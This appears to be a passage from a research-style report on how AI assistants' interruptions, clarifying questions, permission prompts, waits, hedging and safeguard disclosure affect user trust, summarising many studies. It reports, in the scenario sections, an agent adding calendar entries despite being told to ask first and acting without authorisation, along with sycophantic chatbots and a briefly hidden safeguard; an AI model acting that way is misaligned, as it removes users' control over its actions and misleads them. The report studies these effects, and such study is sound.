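An interruption does little harm if it comes at a natural stopping point and is easy to ignore. It does more harm if it comes in the middle of a task or has little to do with the user's goal. Trust falls most clearly when an agent disregards how much its user wants to be consulted. Most of the studies are small, and several measured attention or acceptance rather than trust.

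### The cost of resuming a task

An interruption makes a person suspend a task, remember where they were and rebuild their train of thought afterwards. Researchers call the delay before the person resumes work the *resumption lag*. It tends to be longer when the person has more to keep in mind.

Suppose the woman with the ibuprofen question is halfway through a complicated sentence to her sister when her email assistant warns her about the drug. She reads the warning and forgets how she meant to finish the sentence. If the warning appears after she finishes the message but before she sends it, it doesn't interrupt her writing, and she can still change the text.

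Whether an interruption is worth its cost also depends on how often it helps. If *p* is the chance that it is useful, *b* is the time it then saves and *c* is the time needed to read it and resume work, it saves time on average when:

*p* × *b* > *c*

A suggestion that saves five minutes one time in ten saves 30 seconds on average. The user gains time overall if reading it and resuming work takes 10 seconds, but loses time if that takes a minute. An assistant can therefore improve its interruptions by making them more relevant or by choosing moments when the user can resume work quickly.

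Irrelevant interruptions can make an assistant seem incompetent. Interruptions that ignore the user's wishes can raise doubts about whose interests it serves. A user who is only annoyed at losing time may still believe what the assistant says.

### Help that nobody asked for

Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, studied the timing of interruptions in real work. They gave 15 professional developers a code editor with an assistant that offered unrequested suggestions for improving code, and the developers used it on their own projects for five days. The assistant offered suggestions 229 times, at three points: after a developer gave the editor's AI an unclear instruction, after a developer rejected one of the AI's edits, and after a *commit*, when a developer saves a finished set of changes to the project's history. Developers could open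 the suggestion, dismiss it or ignore it.

*Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar one-week study with 16 people who wrote texts of their own choosing. Participants set up AI "partners", such as one that suggests evidence for weak claims, and chose which events could trigger them. The partners made 1,100 suggestions. Each first appeared as a small tag that the writer could open or ignore.

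| Moment | Suggestions | Opened | Not opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: after a commit | 155 | 52% | 48% dismissed or ignored |
| Coding: after an unclear instruction | 35 | 46% | 23% dismissed, 31% ignored |
| Coding: after rejecting an AI edit | 39 | 31% | 62% dismissed, about 8% ignored |
| Writing: after selecting text | 145 | 65% | 35% ignored |
| Writing: at the end of a sentence | 295 | 44% | 56% ignored |
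| Writing: after a long pause | 660 | 36% | 64% ignored |

The coding results fit the idea that interruptions are less disruptive between tasks. After a commit, developers no longer need to keep the details of the change in mind, and some are already thinking about its quality. Developers who have just rejected an edit are still working on the problem, and one compared the suggestions at that point to advertising.

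These moments differ in more than timing, however. A developer who has just rejected an edit has seen the AI get something wrong, which is a reason to dismiss its next offer whenever it comes. The gap between 46% and 52% could easily be chance, because only 35 offers followed unclear instructions.

Developers may also open a suggestion without trusting it. Only 27% of them rated the assistant's suggestions as reliable, and 47% felt comfortable accepting them. They complained that it misunderstood the reasons behind their design choices. Better timing got suggestions read, but it couldn't make up for these misunderstandings.

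The writing study illustrates why good moments to interrupt are hard for software to detect. A writer who pauses may be stuck or concentrating. Selecting a passage is a clearer sign that the writer wants to change something. Participants had the AI edit their text after 54% of suggestions triggered by a selection, compared with 12% of those triggered by a pause.

Participants ignored 58% of the writing suggestions, yet their satisfaction with the support averaged 8.2 out of 10 and rose over the week. They could ignore a tag by continuing to type, so an unwanted suggestion was little trouble. They had also designed the partners themselves, which probably made them more tolerant than people who get an assistant they didn't choose.

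A more intrusive helper did worse in *Oops, Not Now* (Li, Maram and colleagues, 2026). Ten people with computer science degrees played a puzzle game about parallel programming, one level with an AI helper and another with charts of other players' solutions. By default, the helper sent a message each time a player added a new link to the board.

Four of the ten players objected to these interruptions, and at least five minimised or abandoned the helper. Average frustration was 56.5 out of 100 with the helper and 43.2 with the charts. The players who objected to the interruptions rarely objected to the content, and several liked the helper's explanations when they asked for them. One player pointed out that the helper commented on every update, even when the player hadn't finished making changes.

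Other faults also drove players away, so the study can't show how much of the damage the interruptions caused. Some replies seemed generic, and one player lost trust after reading advice about a piece no longer on the board. Advice that was correct when written can make the helper look incompetent if it arrives too late.

Unrequested help can be welcome when it follows the task closely. *Pro²Assist* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for augmented reality glasses that tracks each step of a practical task, such as making tea, and displays guidance as the user needs it. Of the 20 people in a user study, 90% found it useful, and agreement was strongest among those who didn't know the task. Beginners often need to know what comes next, so the guidance is more likely to be relevant to them.

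### Withholding suggestions at bad moments

An assistant can also learn when not to interrupt. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) describes a filter built for a tool that suggests code. The filter uses signals such as typing speed, pauses and recent acceptances to estimate how likely the developer is to accept a suggestion. If the estimate is 10% or lower, the tool doesn't generate a suggestion.

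The best predictor of whether a developer would accept a suggestion was whether they had been accepting suggestions recently. Developers were less likely to accept one when they were typing fast with few pauses, or when they were often using the editor's help functions, which may be a sign that someone is struggling with a hard problem.

Before the researchers added a filter, developers accepted 18.4% of 2,319 suggestions. Afterwards, the filter suppressed 35% of requests, and developers accepted 34.2% of the 1,422 suggestions that remained.

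The filter probably caused only part of the increase in acceptance from 18.4% to 34.2%. In an earlier test on stored data, it removed 41.6% of the suggestions that developers had rejected and 3.5% of those they had accepted. Removing suggestions at those rates would raise acceptance only to about 27%. Developers may have become more receptive because they saw fewer bad suggestions, but they may also have got used to the tool or moved on to different tasks. The study compared two periods rather than two randomly assigned groups, and only nine developers used the tool regularly.

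### When an agent oversteps

An agent can prepare material for later, suggest an action and wait for approval, or act on its own. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, call this the agent's *intervention depth*. They asked 30 students and professionals to imagine being the user in written scenarios. In 88.3% of comparisons between two agents that produced equally good work, participants chose the one that matched the user's preferred depth.

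In one scenario, a user taking a language class tells an agent to always ask before adding review sessions to the calendar. On day 2, the agent proposes a session and waits for approval. On day 4, it adds a session without asking and tells the user afterward. The slot is free, the details are correct and the user can delete the entry, so the agent's only fault is ignoring the instruction.

Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 at three points in the simulated week. Average trust fell by 1.86 points when an agent violated a user preference it had previously respected, and rose by 1.27 points when an agent respected a preference it had previously violated.

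Trust also recovered only partly when an agent respected the preference, violated it and then respected it again. It began at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, although participants rated the agent's last choice highly appropriate (4.71). Trust might have recovered further if the simulated week had been longer. Overall trust in the banking chatbot that Følstad and colleagues tested also recovered only partly.

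These losses may be larger than those from ordinary badly timed help, because the users in the scenarios had repeatedly stated their preference and the agent was disobeying an instruction. In the calendar scenario, the agent lost trust by not interrupting, so reducing interruptions doesn't always protect trust.

### When a clarifying question saves work

A clarifying question is worthwhile when answering it is less trouble for the user, on average, than letting the assistant guess and dealing with any mistake. Suppose answering takes 20 seconds, including the time to refocus. If a wrong guess would waste ten minutes, asking saves time on average when the chance of a wrong guess is above about 3%. If the user could correct a wrong guess in 30 seconds, asking saves time on average only when that chance is above about 67%.

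If the user has left the desk, an agent that stops to ask may wait an hour for a 20-second answer. It is usually better to ask at the start, while the user is still thinking about the request, or to continue with parts of the work that don't depend on the answer.

The user also has to be able to answer the assistant's question. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a side panel next to an AI agent that listed decisions the agent had made without instructions, such as how to calculate the number of dishes for a shared meal. One designer had no interest in the choice of algorithm, which she had deliberately left to the agent, but wanted to know where it had got the font and spacing.

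The panel lets the agent make an assumption and keep working instead of asking, and the user can object if the assumption is wrong. Six of the 16 participants found unwanted decisions through the panel while the agent was still running. This works well when a choice is easy to reverse, but the agent needs an answer before something like a payment or a deletion.

According to ai-agent-economy, Anthropic found in *Claude Code Auto Mode* that its coding agent, Claude Code, stops to ask for clarification twice as often as users stop it. This comparison doesn't show how many of the questions were useful, because an agent that asked about everything would also stop often.

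### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

A permission prompt is a request for the user to approve a specific action, such as running a command or changing a file. Claude Code originally showed one by default before each of these actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show that users approve prompts without reading them, because most commands are safe and a careful reader would approve those too.

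An experiment in the same article gives better evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

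The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. The decline could also partly reflect who reached 50 prompts, since people who click quickly get through more of them. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that most users check each command.

Frequent prompts can take up a lot of the user's attention and prevent few errors. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous command, the user refuses 13.6% of those commands, and each prompt takes five seconds. The user would answer about 7,350 prompts, taking roughly ten hours, for each dangerous command they stopped.

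Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either used a mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off. These figures show that users rely on the agent, but they aren't much evidence of trust, because someone may turn off the prompts either because they trust the agent or because they can't get any work done with them. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that a user who has to approve every step can't start a large task and walk away.

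In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. A classifier checks each action and blocks risky ones. Claude then looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment, including 800 that testers approved. It allowed only six that testers stopped. This supports replacing routine prompts with an automatic check, although Anthropic was testing its own product and the experiment didn't measure how often the classifier blocks safe commands. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes themselves.

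### How experience changes supervision

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer individual steps but stop the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. The wiki jc-aiwiki gives figures from the same Anthropic study. Use of automatic approval rises from 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to more than 40% among those with at least 750, while the rate at which users stop the agent rises from 5% after about ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users.

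These trends are compatible. Someone who approves each step can prevent a mistake by rejecting the step, while someone who has turned on automatic approval has to stop the agent. People who stop the agent more often may therefore be supervising it differently rather than trusting it less.

More automatic approval isn't purely a sign of growing trust. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, reproduced in The Greek Courier, 2026) notes that manual approval is the default, so part of the change may come from users adjusting the settings to their preferences as they get to know the product. Experienced users are also a selected group, because people who disliked the agent are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

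### Waiting for an agent

An agent also breaks the user's flow when it makes them wait. Pu and colleagues call a wait of up to a few minutes a *micro-wait*, which is too long to watch comfortably but too short to start something else. Such waits are common. The median turn in Claude Code takes about 45 seconds, according to jc-aiwiki. By a long-standing guideline for software design, people lose attention after about ten seconds.

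Pu and colleagues first interviewed 12 people who used agents daily. Ten often watched the agent work to catch mistakes, but many found its running commentary hard to follow and felt they were wasting time. Eleven sometimes switched to other work, and seven picked up their phones or opened social media. They struggled to plan because they couldn't tell how long a wait would last.

An agent may finish, get stuck or ask a question at any moment, so users who start something else while they wait have to monitor both tasks. One participant described constantly checking back. After an ordinary interruption, by contrast, a person returns to a task that has stayed as they left it.

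The researchers then tested the side panel with 16 people, who built web tools or made short videos with an agent. Each did one task with the panel and one without it. The panel listed the agent's decisions, suggested ideas and let the user discuss the task without disturbing the agent. The table gives the main results, with ratings shown as medians on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Without the panel | With the panel |
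|---|---|---|
| Median wait | 76 seconds | 72 seconds |
| Waiting time spent on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Feeling that attention was fragmented | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Feeling of making progress during the wait | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The panel kept people on the task but made the wait more tiring. Some participants felt overwhelmed when a new suggestion arrived while they were still considering the last one. A wait can also be a useful rest, and one interviewee didn't want software to fill every gap. Five participants said novelty had affected their engagement, so the benefits might fade with regular use.

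The experiment measured attention and effort, but not trust. Pu and colleagues cite earlier findings that delays affect people's trust in generative AI, and that visible signs of effort can make people rate a result more highly regardless of its quality. A progress display could therefore make a wait more pleasant while making trust less accurate. One person they interviewed couldn't judge what the agent was doing and said "I basically trust it", which sounds more like a lack of alternatives than calibrated trust.

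### Running out of allowance

Many AI services limit how much someone can use them in a given period. The evidence on how these limits affect trust is indirect. In one scenario from the study by Oh and colleagues, a user is finishing a job application with an AI service and has ten points of allowance left, eight of which the application needs. The agent could use six points on an unrequested draft for the user's next application, which would leave too few to finish the current one before the deadline.

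Participants considered this scenario and two others in which unrequested work competed with the user's task for computing power. Across all three, they accepted immediate help in only 26.7% of cases, even though the work was correct. They accepted help that the agent prepared overnight in 97.8% of cases, even when they would have to correct it the next morning.

Participants still preferred the overnight version in 64.4% of cases when immediate help used nothing the user needed and took only ten minutes to review, so scarce resources don't fully explain this preference. Participants seem to have wanted to protect their concentration as well as their allowance.

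In the scenario, an agent wastes the user's allowance rather than the user using it up. But a limit that stops work midway should make the work hard to resume. The user can't choose when to stop, may be left with half-finished work, and has to remember or write down where it stood until the allowance renews. A fallback to a weaker model would at least let them continue. A warning before a large task could let them choose a better stopping point, and would probably damage trust less than a sudden stop.

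### Interruptions that people accept

People seem most willing to accept an interruption when it lets them prevent a mistake they care about. Oh and colleagues asked participants to choose between two agents. One let the user intervene as much as they preferred but left out some details, while the other did complete work but ignored that preference. When the user wanted to approve actions first, participants made 68.3% of their choices in favor of the agent that asked, even though its work was incomplete.

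When the user had told the agent to act without asking, participants chose the agent that obeyed only 15.0% of the time and the agent that asked unnecessarily the other 85%. They tolerated a needless question much more readily than an unauthorised action. The content of the work may have contributed to this, because the obedient agent had already carried out an incomplete job, while the other agent had proposed a complete one and was waiting for approval.

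Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes the direction of the work in terms the user can judge, and changing it early can save a lot of effort. Plans may also contain more to object to than single commands do, so users' closer attention to plans may not explain the whole gap.

Some developers in the study by Kuo and colleagues valued the assistant's review after each commit as a second check on their code. The assistant pointed out a possible file-loading error that one developer had missed while following a software library's instructions. That developer wanted the review to start automatically after every commit. Another found it annoying to keep dismissing offers, so users need a way to turn off even well-timed checks.

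Users may also be more willing to accept interruptions when a mistake would affect other people. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own coding because he doesn't want to keep clicking "approve". When Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he switches back to approving each review himself. He is one satisfied customer whom Anthropic chose to feature, but he uses the same agent in both cases and accepts the interruptions only when his colleagues would see its mistakes.

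## Does admitting uncertainty and limits make an assistant seem more or less reliable?

An answer that opens with "I'm not sure, but" seems less reliable than the same answer without those words, and people are less likely to follow it. General warnings that an assistant can make mistakes have little effect on trust. Telling people before they start how often a system fails can make them more willing to accept it. In the short run, admitting uncertainty seldom makes an assistant seem more trustworthy, but it can help people avoid mistakes if they have another way to find the answer.

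### The calibration gap

A company can display a *general warning*, such as a line under the chat window saying the assistant can make mistakes. It can *set expectations* before use by describing the assistant's weaknesses, for example that it often gets drug interactions wrong. Or the assistant can attach a *hedge*, an expression of doubt, to a particular answer. If the woman asking about ibuprofen reads "I'm not sure, but the dose on the packet should be safe", she gets an answer and a reason to check it, whereas an abstention would express only the doubt.

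Disclosing uncertainty can affect how reliable an assistant seems, how much people rely on it and how accurate their decisions are, but not necessarily in the same way. Suppose a woman asks what dose of a medicine to give her mother, and the assistant hedges its answer. She might find the answer less reliable but give the dose anyway. Or she might check with a pharmacist who confirms it, in which case the hedge changes her behavior but her mother still takes the same dose.

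The *calibration gap* is the difference between how often users think an assistant is right and how often it is right. If users think 85% of its answers are right but only 65% are, the gap is 20 percentage points.

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, of which 65 are right, and users at first think each one has an 85% chance of being right. The assistant then hedges on the 40 answers it is least sure of, of which 14 are right. Users' confidence in the hedged answers falls to 35%. Their confidence in the other 60, of which 51 are right, stays at 85%. Their average confidence is now 65%, which matches the assistant's accuracy.

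If the assistant instead hedged on all 100 answers, users' confidence in each might fall to 65%. The average would again match, but users would be no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

| | No hedges | Hedges on the 40 least certain answers | Hedges on every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration gap | 20 points | 0 | 0 |
| Average confidence in right answers | 85% | 74% | 65% |
| Average confidence in wrong answers | 85% | 48% | 65% |
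| Errors a user finds by checking 40 answers | 14 | 26 | 14 |

The last row assumes that users check the hedged answers when only some are hedged, and otherwise check 40 at random. Hedging every answer can also lower users' confidence too far. If it fell to 50%, they would underestimate the assistant by 15 points.

### General warnings

Metzger and colleagues found in 2024 that the assertiveness of a chatbot's style affected users' trust, but disclaimers about its limits did not (reported in Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, 2026). A disclaimer may therefore have no effect when the chatbot sounds sure of every answer.

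Explaining how a system works has a similarly weak effect. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran an experiment with 4,927 people representative of US adults. Participants read answers from Google's AI Overviews on subjects such as vaccines, taxes and inflation, and rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer seemed. Some also saw Google's explanation of the technology, including its drawbacks. On average, the explanation changed neither their trust nor their willingness to share the answer with a friend.

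The explanation raised trust among people who had never used generative AI. Its candour may have had little to do with this, because the text also described how high-quality web results reduce hallucination. A notice that both admits limits and reassures can make newcomers more confident.

A warning can also change people's opinion of a chatbot without weakening its influence on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports this result for chatbots that flatter their users. The study measured influence by asking participants how much they felt they were in the right in an incident with another person, and whether they should apologise or make amends.

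General warnings probably have little effect because they apply equally to every answer, so they don't help users identify which ones are wrong. Many users already know that chatbots make mistakes, and they may stop noticing a warning that never changes.

### Setting expectations before use

The main experiment on setting expectations predates today's assistants. In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) built a "Scheduling Assistant" that highlighted meeting requests in emails and offered to add the meetings to a calendar. In early tests, people expected it to be right about 75% of the time, so the researchers set its accuracy at 50% to disappoint most users.

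They then tried three ways of preparing people for its mistakes: a gauge that showed the expected accuracy, example sentences that explained how the system recognised a request, and a slider that let users adjust how readily it flagged an email. The research included two studies, with 150 and 400 participants.

The system came in two versions with the same accuracy. One rarely raised false alarms but missed more real requests, and the other did the reverse. Participants thought the version with more false alarms was more accurate and accepted it more readily. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that a false alarm is easier to recover from, because a user can ignore a needless highlight but has to enter a missed meeting by hand.

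Preparing people for mistakes significantly raised satisfaction and acceptance for the version that missed more requests, which was the less popular one. This fits the Expectation Confirmation Model from marketing research, in which satisfaction depends on how experience compares with expectations. Someone who expects a system to be right half the time is less disappointed by that accuracy than someone who expects more.

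The result supports honesty about limits, but some of the benefit may have come from the control the slider gave people. Users could also see the assistant's mistakes by reading the email. Someone who asks a chatbot about drug interactions usually can't tell whether the answer is wrong, so they may never learn from experience that the warning was accurate.

A chatbot's accuracy also varies far more between tasks than a single-purpose tool's, so one percentage could mislead. The mental health professional who wanted chatbots to come with something like a list of side effects was proposing a more specific statement of what goes wrong and when. None of these experiments tested such a list.

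### What models know and what people think they know

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and these probabilities carry some information about whether its answer is right. Users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of this information reaches them.

Two older models, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Across two experiments, 301 people in the United States each saw 40 questions with a model's answer, usually with an explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

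Steyvers and colleagues use "calibration gap" in a slightly different sense from the one above. They first calculate how far confidence is from accuracy, once for people and once for the model, and then compare the two errors. To get each error, they sort the answers into groups by confidence and average the differences:

calibration error = sum over all groups of (*n* / *N*) × |confidence − accuracy|

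Here *n* is the number of answers in a group and *N* is the total number. In the example with no hedges, every answer falls into one group with 85% confidence and 65% accuracy, so the error is 20 percentage points.

People's calibration error was much larger than the models'. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated how often the models were right. With GPT-3.5, the error was about 29 points, whether or not people considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic.

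The researchers also measured *discrimination*, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model and type of question | Discrimination by the model's own confidence | Discrimination by people who read its normal explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
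| GPT-4o, trivia | 78% | 59% |

The models' own probabilities predicted fairly well which answers were right, but people reading the explanations did little better than chance. For comparison, the well-placed hedges in the worked example would give 76%, counting ties as half.

The size of people's overestimate may not be the same in everyday use. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People who expected the models to do as well as usual would have overestimated them, even if they judge chatbots reasonably well in daily life. The choice of questions affects the discrimination results less, because those depend on how well people tell right answers from wrong ones rather than on their estimate of overall accuracy.

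### Longer explanations raise confidence

In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length of the replies. Long explanations typically ran to between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones to between 24 and 34. The shortest replies gave only the answer and the level of confidence, in about nine words.

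People were rightly less confident in answers that were worded less certainly. But they were also more confident in longer answers, even though the extra text didn't help them judge whether the answers were correct. Their ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones (discrimination) was 54% with long explanations and 57% with the shortest replies, a difference that could be chance. Someone who reads "I'm not sure" followed by three detailed paragraphs may therefore be more confident than the opening words justify.

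Li and Aral found that adding source links to AI answers also raised trust in them, and that invalid or made-up links raised it as much as real ones.

Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why models write such convincing explanations for doubtful answers. One is that models are trained on people's preferences, which tend to favour long and detailed replies. The other is that once a model has given an answer, the most probable next text is text that supports it. The experiments don't test either possibility.

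The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to be "not sure" when that confidence was low, "somewhat sure" when it was medium and "sure" when it was high. In these ratings, people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy than with normal explanations, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But no participant used an assistant whose hedges were consistently informative, so the study can't show whether people would learn to rely on such hedges.

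Matching the hedges to the model's confidence helped participants judge its answers, but it didn't make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They could recognise a doubtful answer without knowing a better one. They kept the model's answer in 82% of cases. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions.

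### How hedges change what people do

Small changes in wording can greatly affect how much people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people in a simulated trivia task relied on an answer, depending on the phrase that introduced it.

| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
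| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Every figure is a multiple of 4%, which suggests that the figure for each phrase is based on only about 25 judgements. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore be due to chance, but the gap between "not sure" and "sure" is far too large for that.

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges in a more realistic setting. The researchers asked 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers that the researchers had adapted from real Microsoft Copilot answers and presented as coming from a fictional search engine called "AI system A". Everyone could also search the web.

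One of these three groups saw answers without hedges. The other two saw hedges on half the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems"). The system was right on four of the eight questions, and the researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other.

| Measure | No AI | Plain answers | First-person hedges | General hedges |
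|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with the system's | 58% | 81% | 75% | 78% |
| Confidence in the system's answers (1–5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Belief that the system is trustworthy (1–5) | – | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| Desire to use the system (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |
| Final answer was correct | 74% | 64% | 73% | 68% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement, confidence and the desire to use the system compared with plain answers. They also made people's final answers more accurate. General hedges lowered agreement and confidence and raised accuracy too, but these changes were smaller and could be due to chance.

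The two kinds of hedge may have different effects because people attribute the doubt to different causes. Of those who saw first-person hedges, 21% attributed the doubt to the system's limits, compared with 7% of those who saw general hedges. People in the general group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. They may have taken "it's not clear" as a description of medical knowledge rather than of the assistant's own weakness.

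Even with hedges, people relied on the system too much. On questions the system got wrong, people who saw its answers without hedges were right 33% of the time, while people with no AI were right 65% of the time. In the group with first-person hedges, people were right 52% of the time when the system's wrong answer was hedged and 44% when it was not. The group with no AI also had the highest overall accuracy, though a more accurate system would have helped more.

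### Why random hedges helped

It seems odd that hedges placed at random made people more accurate. One reason is that the system was wrong half the time, so any cause for doubt was likely to pay off. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 points when the system was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the system was wrong. If *r* is the share of the system's answers that are right, the average effect of a random hedge is:

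−3.0 × *r* + 8.4 × (1 − *r*)

This is positive only when *r* is below about 74%. If the system were right 90% of the time, random hedges would make people's answers about two points less accurate. The calculation assumes that people would react to hedges the same way if the system were more reliable, and it uses estimates with wide margins of error. Still, it suggests that the benefit Kim and colleagues found might disappear with an accurate assistant unless it hedges mainly when it is wrong.

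The other reason is that people could look things up. When a first-person hedge appeared, participants said they had based 34% of their final answers partly on their own web search, up from 23%. Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues had only their own knowledge to fall back on, which probably explains why better-placed hedges didn't improve their decisions.

However, people's reports of checking sources are not fully reliable. Kim and colleagues' participants said they had used their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72% of questions, depending on the group, but they clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading the link titles as reading the sources. Degachi and colleagues cite later research in which people who clicked on sources made more accurate decisions, though few people click.

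Marking doubtful text can make people check less. In one part of their experiment, Li and Aral highlighted text in orange where the AI supposedly had low confidence. In some answers, they also highlighted high-confidence text in green. Trust and willingness to share fell with or without the green highlighting, but fell less with it. Participants also clicked less and spent less time on the results.

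Li and Aral conclude that showing the AI's confidence, whether high or low, lowers trust. But green text, which marked high confidence, always appeared with orange text, which marked low confidence, so the orange text could have caused the whole drop. Participants also spent less time, whereas those in Kim and colleagues' study did extra searching, perhaps because Li and Aral's participants had no question to get right. People who don't need a correct answer may simply discard one that looks doubtful.

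### Whether assistants can place hedges well

A hedge can only be as informative as the model's estimate of its own accuracy. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that current models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. An assistant that hedged according to these estimates would hedge too little on hard tasks, where users most need a warning, and too much on the easiest ones, where they don't need one. Models that reason before answering gave more nuanced estimates.

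Showing a number instead of a phrase wouldn't solve this problem. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which displaying a system's numerical confidence improved people's performance, but they note that people often misread probabilities and tend to find words more intuitive. A figure such as "90% sure" also looks precise, so an overconfident one could mislead people more than a vague phrase would.

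### Does candour build trust?

People often argue that an assistant earns trust by admitting what it doesn't know. Users might respect its honesty, or conclude that they can believe it when it doesn't hedge.

The experiment by Kim and colleagues offers little support for either idea. Hedges didn't raise participants' trust in the system, a score that combined its ability, good intentions and integrity, or their sense that they understood it. Confidence in the answers without hedges was 3.88 in the first-person group, no higher than the 3.95 that people gave to plain answers. In the study by Nahar and colleagues, outright abstentions also didn't raise the perceived accuracy of an assistant's other answers.

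Most people apparently took the hedges at face value and lowered their confidence accordingly. When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 102 of the 186 people who saw hedges thought it had been unable to answer the question, for example because it had found conflicting information. Only a few suggested that it was avoiding liability or trying to appear more human.

This lower confidence was partly justified, because the system was right only half the time. The fall in people's desire to use the system is a bigger problem for a developer, but the study measured only what people said they intended, in a single session of about 20 minutes. The hedges were also unrelated to the system's mistakes, so participants had no reason to come to see it as a good judge of its own answers.

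Admitting uncertainty or limits seems to work better when the admission is accurate and users can see that it is. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment with a music recommender in which accurate signals of confidence raised trust the most, without encouraging people to rely on it too much. Setting honest expectations also made people more willing to accept the Scheduling Assistant. Users could judge both systems' mistakes for themselves, because a listener knows whether she likes a song and an office worker can see whether an email asks for a meeting. The woman with the ibuprofen question can't check the assistant's answer this way, so she may never learn that its doubts were well founded.

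People don't reliably learn an assistant's weaknesses by looking for them. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the United States to look for problematic, questionable or unfair responses from a chatbot. Over 551 conversations, participants mostly tested subjects from their own everyday use, and they often failed to find the problems they expected. Overall, they rated the chatbot as more trustworthy afterwards, whether or not they had detected a problem. People who trusted it more at the start were less likely to flag anything.

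Someone who looks for flaws in a chatbot and finds none has some reason to trust it more, but only if the search was good enough to reveal any that existed. Jan Tolsdorf explains in the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction* that ordinary users lack effective ways to test a model systematically, particularly for subtle harms such as implicit bias. They tend to test for obvious failures, such as giving instructions for illegal acts, and treat a pass as a sign that the model is generally reliable.

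A rise in trust is harder to justify among people who did find problems. They may have gained confidence simply from using a fluent, helpful chatbot, since the researchers found that participants judged trustworthiness largely by performance and usefulness. A professional tone, fast replies and the mere presence of citations also contributed. A few visible errors don't seem to outweigh these impressions, at least within one session.

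This makes it hard for a candid assistant to compete with one that sounds sure of everything. The candid assistant's hedges lower users' confidence immediately, while a more confident rival's errors may go unnoticed or do little damage to its reputation. The University of Maryland article suggests that future chatbots might deliberately break their polished tone to make people stop and verify what they read. Hedging doubtful answers is a simple way to do that, but some users may like the assistant less as a result.

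## Should users be told when a safeguard blocks or changes an answer?

Companies should usually tell users when a safeguard blocks or weakens an answer. Someone who doesn't know an answer has been weakened may rely on it too much, and people who learn that a company secretly weakens some answers have a reason to doubt the others. The main argument against telling users is that attackers can study a visible safeguard, so developers may have to make it broader and block more harmless requests. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with visible safeguards and a hidden one, which it dropped after about a day of protests.

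### A visible fallback and a hidden limit

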